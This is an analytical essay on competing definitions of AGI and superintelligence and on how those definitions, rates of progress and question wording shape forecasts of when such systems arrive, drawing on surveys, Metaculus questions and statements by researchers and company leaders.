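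OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was more cautious that spring and said he was "70 to 80%" there. He expected that within a couple of years AI would be able to do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer, though it would still be uneven. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, he went further, telling reporters that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era" and that people might later decide that Astra had begun it. Siegler reports in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* that Brockman also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". Three days later Huang posted that "AGI has arrived".

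AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither of them gave a definition or a test in September. We can still apply Brockman's standard from the spring. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer, and 57.9 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where the model works by typing commands. Those are good results on tasks meant to be hard, and without scores from ordinary office workers we can't say that people would do better. But they don't show that Astra can do almost any intellectual task on a computer.

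Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age.

### The objections to Brockman and Huang

Legg said it was premature to claim that AGI had been achieved, according to a *Financial Times* report on 16 September summarised by CNA. He was still waiting for even minimal AGI. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Such failures would rule out AGI if the definition requires all human abilities, but not if it requires only most of them. Johnson didn't believe that Astra was AGI because she thought there was no stable definition to judge it by. The lack of a stable definition would also prevent anyone from concluding that Astra isn't AGI.

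The psychologist Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". He also pointed to ten tasks that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had chosen for a bet. They include following the plot of a new film, learning a new video game within hours, writing legal briefs without inventing cases, and translating mathematicians' proofs into a form that a computer can check. AI can now do at least some of this proof translation, since Claude has translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Three of the other tasks are writing a book worthy of a Pulitzer, writing a screenplay worthy of an Oscar, and making a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize.

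Marcus and Brundage treat success at eight of the ten tasks as strong evidence of generality. Three of the ten require prize-winning work, so a system would have to do at least one of those to reach eight, and very few people could. The research firm Forrester makes a similar complaint in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. It accuses Marcus, one of the 33 people who signed Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, of moving the debate from that definition to tasks that look more like superintelligence. Forrester has a point about the tasks, but Marcus's first complaint would stand without them, because Huang had announced a result without saying what he had measured.

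Two researchers who wanted general AI long before the big companies did were also unimpressed. Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, that Astra only does things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. The first point is an odd argument against human-level AI, because a machine that could do everything Goertzel can do would be at human level by almost anyone's definition. He may only have meant the things he had asked it to do, however. Joscha Bach objected that a truly intelligent system shouldn't need to take in the whole internet. He wants one that is more compact than a person, has read far less and learns much better. No human meets that standard, which is close to Chollet's idea of intelligence.

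On 10 September the AGI Society, which represents researchers in the field, published its assessment of Astra against tests proposed since 1950. It could cite only results from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game. Other tests on its list need a body. Steve Wozniak's, for example, requires a robot to walk into an unfamiliar house and make coffee. The society concluded that there is no generally accepted test for AGI and that many of the proposed abilities had not been tested in Astra.

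It also warned against adding up the achievements of different systems, since one model may find proofs, another drive cars and a third predict protein structures without any of them being general. For example, OpenAI had just announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, but an internal model more powerful than Astra had found it, and Astra had only helped to check it.

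### Was it here all along?

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks AGI has already arrived. He and Peter Norvig said so in a 2023 essay, and he now tells Musser that "we got AGI when we started to have language". He distinguishes how general a system is from how capable it is, and thinks the first large language models were general although they were barely articulate. Engineers trained them only to predict the next word, but this required so much knowledge of the world that people could then ask them to do almost anything.

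Musser mentions as a possible difficulty that people who lose their language through brain damage can often still do mathematics or play chess, so language and general thinking are separable in people. Agüera y Arcas answers that the two don't separate cleanly in language models.

A more serious difficulty is that generality is too easy to achieve if no minimum level of performance is required. A program that answered every question with random words would attempt every task. To exclude it, we must require some success at each kind of task, which reopens the argument about how much is enough. The early models did meet a low requirement of this sort. Morris and colleagues called such systems "emerging AGI", so they and Agüera y Arcas may disagree about little more than whether to include the word "emerging".

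In this table, "never tested" means that nobody has published a test of a real system against the whole criterion:

| Definition | What a system must do | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Outperform people at most economically valuable work | Never tested |
| DeepMind's levels, "competent" | Match the median skilled adult at most tasks | Never tested on an agreed set of tasks |
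| Burnell and colleagues | No pass mark, only a profile of ten faculties | Never tested, and many of the tests don't exist |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Get full marks for ten abilities | GPT-5 failed with 57%; the paper predates the models of 2026 |
| Legg, minimal AGI | Do the cognitive tasks we expect of people in general | Not met, in Legg's judgement |
| Hassabis | Have all human cognitive abilities | Never tested, but one clear gap is enough to fail |
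| Chen and colleagues | Do almost all cognitive tasks that a person can, without perfection | Met, in their judgement |
| Huang in March | Create an app briefly worth a billion dollars | Met, according to Huang; never tested |
| Brockman in the spring | Do almost any intellectual task on a computer | Astra's scores fall short of showing this |
| Marcus and Brundage | Do at least eight of ten set tasks | Never tested in full |
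| Bach | Learn much better than people from far less text | Not met |
| Agüera y Arcas | Attempt an open-ended range of tasks with some success | Met by the first large language models |

Each verdict of "met" depends on somebody's judgement or on a very low bar. One of the gaps would be fairly easy to fill, because Hendrycks and colleagues describe their tasks in enough detail for anyone to try them by hand. Publishing a leading late-2026 model's score alongside those of a few hundred educated adults would be more informative than another announcement about general intelligence.

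### Superintelligence and driving lessons

After Alpöge announced his proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, the argument moved on to superintelligence. Elon Musk said that it had arrived and welcomed the world to the "Singularity". Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, largely agreed, Hindustan Times reports. He considers the proof the greatest intellectual feat in history. He thinks that by late 2024 AI could already do mathematics harder than anything in everyday engineering or business, and that it has now passed the difficulty of nearly every human field. If AI still can't do the work in some fields, he says, it lacks context and know-how, and "lack of raw intelligence was not the bottleneck".

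Yann LeCun replied to Musk on 22 November, in a post quoted by NDTV (2026), calling today's AI "a rather strange kind of superintelligence". He said that we still have no level-5 self-driving cars, which could drive anywhere a person could, even though companies have billions of hours of training data and most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. He added that no robot can come close to what an eight-year-old does without training.

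Other users objected that a 17-year-old has had 17 years of training. This repeats the argument about pretraining, but it does little here to support the case for machine intelligence. Seventeen years contain about 100,000 waking hours. If LeCun's figure is right, the companies have at least ten thousand times as much data, and most of theirs is about driving. Another user said that superhuman self-driving cars were already carrying passengers. Driverless taxis operate in several cities, but only in areas and conditions their operators have approved, so they are not level 5.

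LeCun's example is good evidence that current methods learn to drive inefficiently. It is weaker evidence about Claude, because the systems that drive cars are not the ones that worked on the Riemann hypothesis, and Claude hasn't been taught to drive. It is irrelevant under a definition that leaves out physical skills, such as the one from Hendrycks and colleagues. It does count against Musk's claim if superintelligence means being better than people at everything.

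Wang's argument has a different weakness. It assumes that tasks lie on a single scale of difficulty, so that whoever can do the hardest can do the rest. People once believed roughly that about chess, and Deep Blue proved them wrong. Claude can do a far wider range of tasks than Deep Blue could, but we know that from its other work, not from the proof. Claude also had help finding the proof. Wang also sets aside context and know-how, which workers pick up on the job. Many of the definitions above count the ability to pick them up as part of intelligence, and GPT-5 scored zero for storing what it learned.

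## How do definitions change forecasts of machine capability?

Musk, Wang and LeCun were arguing about whether machines had already passed a threshold, whereas forecasters have to say when machines will pass one. Suppose one forecaster expects AGI in 2028 and another expects it in 2040. Their disagreement is strictly about the definition of AGI only if they have different thresholds in mind. They may instead expect different rates of progress toward the same threshold, or disagree about how far today's systems have got and what evidence would show that one had passed it.

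### How much each disagreement is worth

One way to measure ability is by the longest task a system can complete, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. Suppose a system can now do 16-hour tasks, and that this length doubles every four months. It then needs log₂(*T*/16) doublings to reach a task of *T* hours. A month of full-time work (167 hours) is 3.4 doublings away, and a year (2,000 hours) is 7.0. This table shows the waits at that rate and at a slower one:

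| Doubling time | Wait for a work-month | Wait for a work-year | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 14 months | 28 months | 14 months |
| 7 months | 24 months | 49 months | 25 months |

Someone who defines AGI as doing a year's work will expect it 14 months later than someone who defines it as doing a month's work, even if they agree about everything else. If progress is slower, the same difference in definition makes a gap of 25 months. So how much a definition changes the forecast depends on the expected rate of progress.

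Evidence can change a forecast about as much as the definition does. A sceptic might say that test tasks are tidier than real ones, and that the system can do only two hours of real work. Two hours has to double three times to reach 16, so all the sceptic's dates are 12 months later at the faster rate and 21 months later at the slower one.

### When a definition requires every ability

Many definitions of AGI set several thresholds. Suppose machines reach human level at five abilities, one each in 2026, 2027, 2028, 2030 and 2041. AGI arrives in 2028 if the definition requires most of these abilities, and in 2041 if it requires all of them. Faster progress on the first four would not change the 2041 date.

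Uncertainty pushes the date back further when a definition of AGI requires several abilities. If each of ten required abilities has a 90 per cent chance of arriving by 2030, and the chances are independent, the chance that all ten arrive by then is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. The true figure would be higher because real abilities aren't independent (better computers help with most of them), but it can't exceed the chance for the least likely ability. A forecaster can therefore be confident about each ability and still doubt that AGI will arrive by 2030.

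### Two similar questions, 69 years apart

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents. One question asked when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another asked when machines could do the same for every occupation. For both questions, AI Impacts told respondents to consider whether automation would be feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it.

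An occupation seems to be made up of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The combined forecasts nevertheless gave a 50 per cent chance of all tasks by 2047 and of all occupations only by 2116. The other rounds had a similar gap:

| Survey | All tasks | All occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | about 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
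| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The first date for occupations comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which put it 122 years away. The last row comes from a survey that AI Impacts ran in December 2024 but didn't publish until September 2026, as Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports. About 10 per cent of the invited researchers replied, and people at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less. The answers also predate AI developments in 2025 and 2026.

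Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations. Only the tasks question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the occupations question, they had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation that they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem harder. Some respondents may also have considered physical work only when they read "occupations", or have ignored the instruction about adoption. The occupations they most often named as among the last to be automated were in computing and mathematics.

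The wording of the question had a large effect on forecasts even when the definition stayed the same. Half of the respondents estimated the year by which there would be a given chance that all tasks were feasible, and the other half estimated the chance that all tasks would be feasible by a given year. The first group's answers implied a 50 per cent chance within 17 years, while the second group's implied a 50 per cent chance within 34 years.

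An earlier survey, conducted in 2019 and reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), set a much lower threshold. It asked researchers when machines would do more than 90 per cent of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Their combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance by 2060, almost the same as the 2061 date that researchers had given in 2016 for every task. The comparison is rough because the two groups were different, but a rewording that should hardly matter seems to have changed researchers' dates by decades, while a real difference in the threshold barely changed them. Many of them were probably answering a vaguer question about when machines will be as clever as people.

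### What would settle each forecast?

The forecasting website Metaculus tries to avoid this by stating resolution criteria, the conditions that decide whether an event has happened. Its question on "weakly general AI" requires a single system to pass a text-only Turing test, resolve ambiguous pronouns, do well on the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from a limited amount of play. Its more demanding question, on the first "general AI system", requires a two-hour Turing test that includes images and sound, high scores on knowledge and programming tests, and a robot that can assemble a complicated model car from the instructions. In late July 2026, forecasters predicted August 2028 for the first question and October 2032 for the second. The model car may well account for much of the difference, since the second question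 can't resolve until a robot can assemble it.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey from April and May 2026. The survey defined AGI as an AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median forecast was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, who have unusually good records at predicting events. Because the forecasts are about when most panellists will agree, an AI could meet the definition some time before the forecast date.

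Shane Legg's test for minimal AGI has two stages. A system must first pass tests of all the cognitive tasks people typically do. Teams of people then get full access to the system and spend months looking for weaknesses, and it counts as AGI if they find none. In December 2025, Legg gave a 50 per cent chance of minimal AGI by 2028, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. In late November 2026, he raised his estimate for AGI before 2028 to 65 per cent, Inc. Russia reports. "By 2028" can include 2028 itself, so the two deadlines may be a year apart, which matters when the date is so close. Because the search for weaknesses takes months, a system built in December 2027 couldn't pass the test until 2028.

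Demis Hassabis's predicted dates for AGI have moved faster. Marcus (2026), in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, compares two of them. At Davos in January, Hassabis said AGI was five to ten years away, or 2031 to 2036. A few months later he said it would come in 2030, give or take a year. By October he expected it in two to three years, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) notes that news outlets disagree about his earlier figures.

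It is hard to tell whether Hassabis changed his mind about progress or relaxed his definition. In January he added physical skills, including those of elite athletes, to his usual list of cognitive abilities, and he thought robots were still "way off" in this area. The October accounts mention the full range of cognitive abilities, but not athletics. If he has dropped athletics, part of the change in his forecast date comes from the change in definition. Marcus shares the January definition and thinks no system will meet it this decade.

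Anthropic gave one of the earliest dates. In March 2025 it told the US government that it expected "powerful AI", with abilities matching or exceeding those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tries to turn this into a testable prediction and is sceptical of it. Anthropic's threshold of "most disciplines" is lower than Hassabis's, but that probably explains only part of why its date is earlier.

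This table puts the main forecasts together:

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast | Made in |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts respondents | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 50% by 2042 | December 2024 |
| AI Impacts respondents | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 50% by 2098 | December 2024 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts | Most panellists agree that AI beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 | April–May 2026 |
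| Metaculus | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 | July 2026 |
| Metaculus | First "general AI system" | October 2032 | July 2026 |
| Hassabis | AI has all human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 | October 2026 |
| AI Futures Project | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 | November 2026 |
| Legg | Minimal AGI | 65% before 2028 | November 2026 |

The definition can't explain all of the difference between forecasts. Automating all white-collar work is close to outperforming professionals in every job that isn't mainly physical, but the two forecasts are more than twenty years apart. Some of that gap exists because one forecast was made months after the other, and much of the rest comes from who made them and how fast they expect progress to be.

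### The same threshold, different dates

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, mostly avoids the term AGI and forecasts narrower milestones, such as the automated coder. In its August 2026 update, the group counts an AI as an automated coder if the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This definition is fairly precise, but no company is likely to face that choice, so someone would have to guess what the company would do.

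AI Futures Project has moved its dates back and forth. In its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, AI automates coding in 2027. That December, its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model, largely because it predicted a smaller speedup of AI research from AI before that point. By April 2026, coding agents had improved faster than the group expected. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) calculated that an automated coder would arrive in 2028 if events continued at about 65 per cent of the speed in *AI 2027*.

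On 5 November, the evaluation organisation METR published an eleven-week investigation of Anthropic. METR found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI (The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project moved his median date for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027 (Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*). Lifland and his colleagues now think such a system will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow development.

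Their definition hadn't changed. In the earlier calculation, halving the doubling time from four months to two would bring the work-year forward from 28 months to 14, about as much as lowering the threshold from a work-year to a work-month. New information about the rate can therefore affect a forecast more than an argument about the threshold. But it doesn't produce agreement, since Mowshowitz read the same report and put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50 per cent.

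Others disagree about the evidence. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that benchmarks favour tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, while real work is messier. In OpenAI's data, the length of real research tasks that its systems completed 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than the AI 2027 scenario or METR's trend would predict. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic because it hasn't published the same kind of detail, so the optimists and the sceptics are relying partly on data from different companies.

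Estimates of how much AI speeds up work at Anthropic depend on what is measured. In interviews and informal polls described by The Indian Express, staff who used the company's most capable internal model thought they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, but the company's measured progress had only about doubled. Someone who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for an experiment to finish, and people may also overestimate how much a tool helps them.

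AI researchers disagreed widely in a small poll even though they were all given the same definition. In October, Cybernews asked 103 of them about a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3 per cent said such a system already existed, 24.3 per cent expected it within two years, 19.4 per cent said three to five years, and 3.9 per cent said it was impossible. Terms like "well-trained person" leave some room for interpretation, but the researchers were all looking at the same AI systems.

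### Precise predictions also miss

In a 1958 paper, Simon and Newell made four predictions for the next ten years. One was that a computer would be world chess champion unless the rules barred it from competing. Another was that a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.

The chess prediction was clear, and it was about thirty years too early because Simon and Newell had misjudged the rate of progress. Deep Blue didn't beat Garry Kasparov until 1997. How wrong they were about the theorem depends on what "discover" and "important" mean. A computer checked cases for the four-colour theorem in 1976, but people had devised the proof. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s. If that was important enough, which is arguable, the prediction came true about 28 years late. If only something like the Riemann hypothesis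 counts, it came true in 2026, about 58 years late, and perhaps not even then, because Alpöge supplied some of the ideas.

In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. His prediction is close to the question about all occupations in the AI Impacts surveys. It was wrong by any reasonable reading, and people often cite it as a reason to distrust forecasts of general AI. It does show that an expert who helped create the field could be far too optimistic.

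Recent forecasts about mathematics have been wrong in the other direction. In 2023, researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing problem such as one of the Clay Institute's Millennium Prize problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis. In a 2025 survey cited by *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter of the experts gave an 81 per cent chance that AI would solve one by 2040, while another quarter gave only 30 per cent. According to Mowshowitz, the Metaculus forecast for the Riemann hypothesis was in the 2040s as recently as July 2026 and about 2035 just before Alpöge announced his proof. Some of those predictions were probably out of date, since many people don't revise their forecasts often, but Mowshowitz doubts that an up-to-date figure would have been near 2026.

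Claude's forecast was no better. Asked for the chance of a proof within a 40-day window, it gave 0.05 per cent and called anything above 0.5 per cent badly miscalibrated. It later identified its biggest mistake as not considering why someone would ask.

Hardly any of these errors came from a vague definition. The meaning of the Riemann hypothesis was not in dispute, even if people could argue about whether Claude or Alpöge deserved credit for the proof. After the proof, traders in a betting market on another Millennium problem, P versus NP, raised the chance of a solution before 2028 from 5 per cent to more than 50 per cent in about a week. Mowshowitz thought this was an overreaction, although he also thought 5 per cent had been too low. The traders had changed their minds about the rate of progress, since the market's question stayed the same throughout.

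Forecasts of coding benchmarks have been wrong too. The AI 2027 scenario predicted that AI agents would solve 85 per cent of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, by the middle of 2025. The best scores from leading companies that August were about 75 per cent. When a question is precise, everyone can see how large the error was, but forecasters can still misjudge how fast AI will improve.

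### How wide is the human range?

The forecast date may change little if the standard is a genius rather than an average person. In *My Childhood Role Model*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky argues that we exaggerate the gap between a "village idiot" and Einstein because we deal only with other people. Both have the same kinds of brain structure, and a chimpanzee couldn't tell them apart. On a scale that includes mice, chimpanzees and possible superintelligences, the two people are almost at the same point.

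If he is right, a machine that improves steadily will pass an average person and then Einstein soon after. The 90th-percentile threshold in the Forecasting Research Institute's definition would then hardly affect the date, but the requirement to cover every non-physical occupation could still delay it a great deal.

At a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that Einstein should be "way off on the right" of Yudkowsky's scale of intelligence. Yudkowsky attributed their disagreement partly to his having read about planet-sized brains when he was twelve, and admitted that science fiction isn't evidence.

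A better reason for doubt is that people with similar brains can differ greatly in what they can do, and engineers may find those gaps hard to close. In chess, thirty years passed between a program first beating an amateur in a tournament game, in 1967, and one beating Kasparov. In Go, AlphaGo went from beating Fan Hui, the European champion, to beating the much stronger Lee Sedol in five months. So the time machines take to cross the human range depends on the task and the method. Legg guesses that full AGI, which includes the greatest human achievements, will come three to six years after minimal AGI (The Decoder). That gap is fairly short, but it matters a lot to someone planning for 2028.

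### When the destination is close

Geoffrey Irving of the UK's AI Security Institute has compared defining AGI to choosing the destination of a road trip, because the exact definition matters more as you get closer to it. If you are driving from Edinburgh to London, you don't need to know the street until you are nearly there.

The doubling calculation shows why this can be true. At four months per doubling, the work-year always comes 14 months after the work-month, whatever the system can do today. Choosing the work-year as the definition would therefore double the wait for a system that can already do 16-hour tasks, but would lengthen it by only 27 per cent, from about 53 months to 67, for a system that can do only one-minute tasks.

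The AI Impacts surveys fit this too, at least in relative terms. The gap between the forecasts for all tasks and all occupations fell from 77 years in 2016 to 56 in 2024, but the wait for all occupations rose from 2.7 times the wait for all tasks to 4.1 times. The comparison with a journey is less apt in another way, because a 77-year gap is already large at the start.

Henry Papadatos, who directs the French organisation SaferAI, made a similar point in January 2026. He thought the term AGI made sense when AGI was still far off and AI systems only played games like chess or Go, but that it means less now that systems are already fairly general (Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*). Mowshowitz lists several events that people mean by their "timelines", including the first system with some particular ability, the first large effect on the physical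 world, the moment when humans stop mattering to AI research, and the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. Someone can expect the first of these events in 2027 without expecting the others that year.

### Is AGI a milestone at all?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think looking for the right definition of AGI is a mistake. In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), they argue that the world won't suddenly transform when a machine reaches any particular level of ability. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. Everyone who watched the first test in 1945 could see that the bomb worked, and its military importance was immediate. If AGI were that kind of event, people wouldn't need to argue about whether it had happened.

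They think the effects of AI depend on people finding uses for it, changing how they work and dealing with the risks, which can take decades. A hospital with a very capable new model still has to connect it to patients' records, decide who is responsible for its mistakes and retrain its staff, whether or not anyone calls the model AGI.

The most serious reply is that AI research may be an exception. An AI company can use a new model in its own laboratory without waiting for hospitals or banks to adopt it. If the model speeds up work on its successor, progress could accelerate before the rest of the economy changes much. METR's report is some evidence that this has begun. Kokotajlo concluded from the report that an intelligence explosion would probably happen in 2027.

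Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that even this doesn't give us a milestone. METR found that progress had roughly doubled in speed and that people were still directing the research, so nobody could point to the day AI took over. Mowshowitz accepts that self-improvement has no exact start but still finds it useful to speak of a point at which it has clearly begun. That seems reasonable, since we can tell a child from an adult even though childhood has no exact end.

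Another reply is that people sometimes need to draw a line even where nothing changes suddenly. Companies' safety policies need conditions that trigger extra precautions. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR, after reading METR's report, thought Anthropic had apparently already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own policy. This is a good argument for having thresholds, but it gives little support for using AGI as one. Anthropic's threshold concerns how fast AI research is going, and a system could cross it without being able to drive a car, remember its colleagues or write a symphony.
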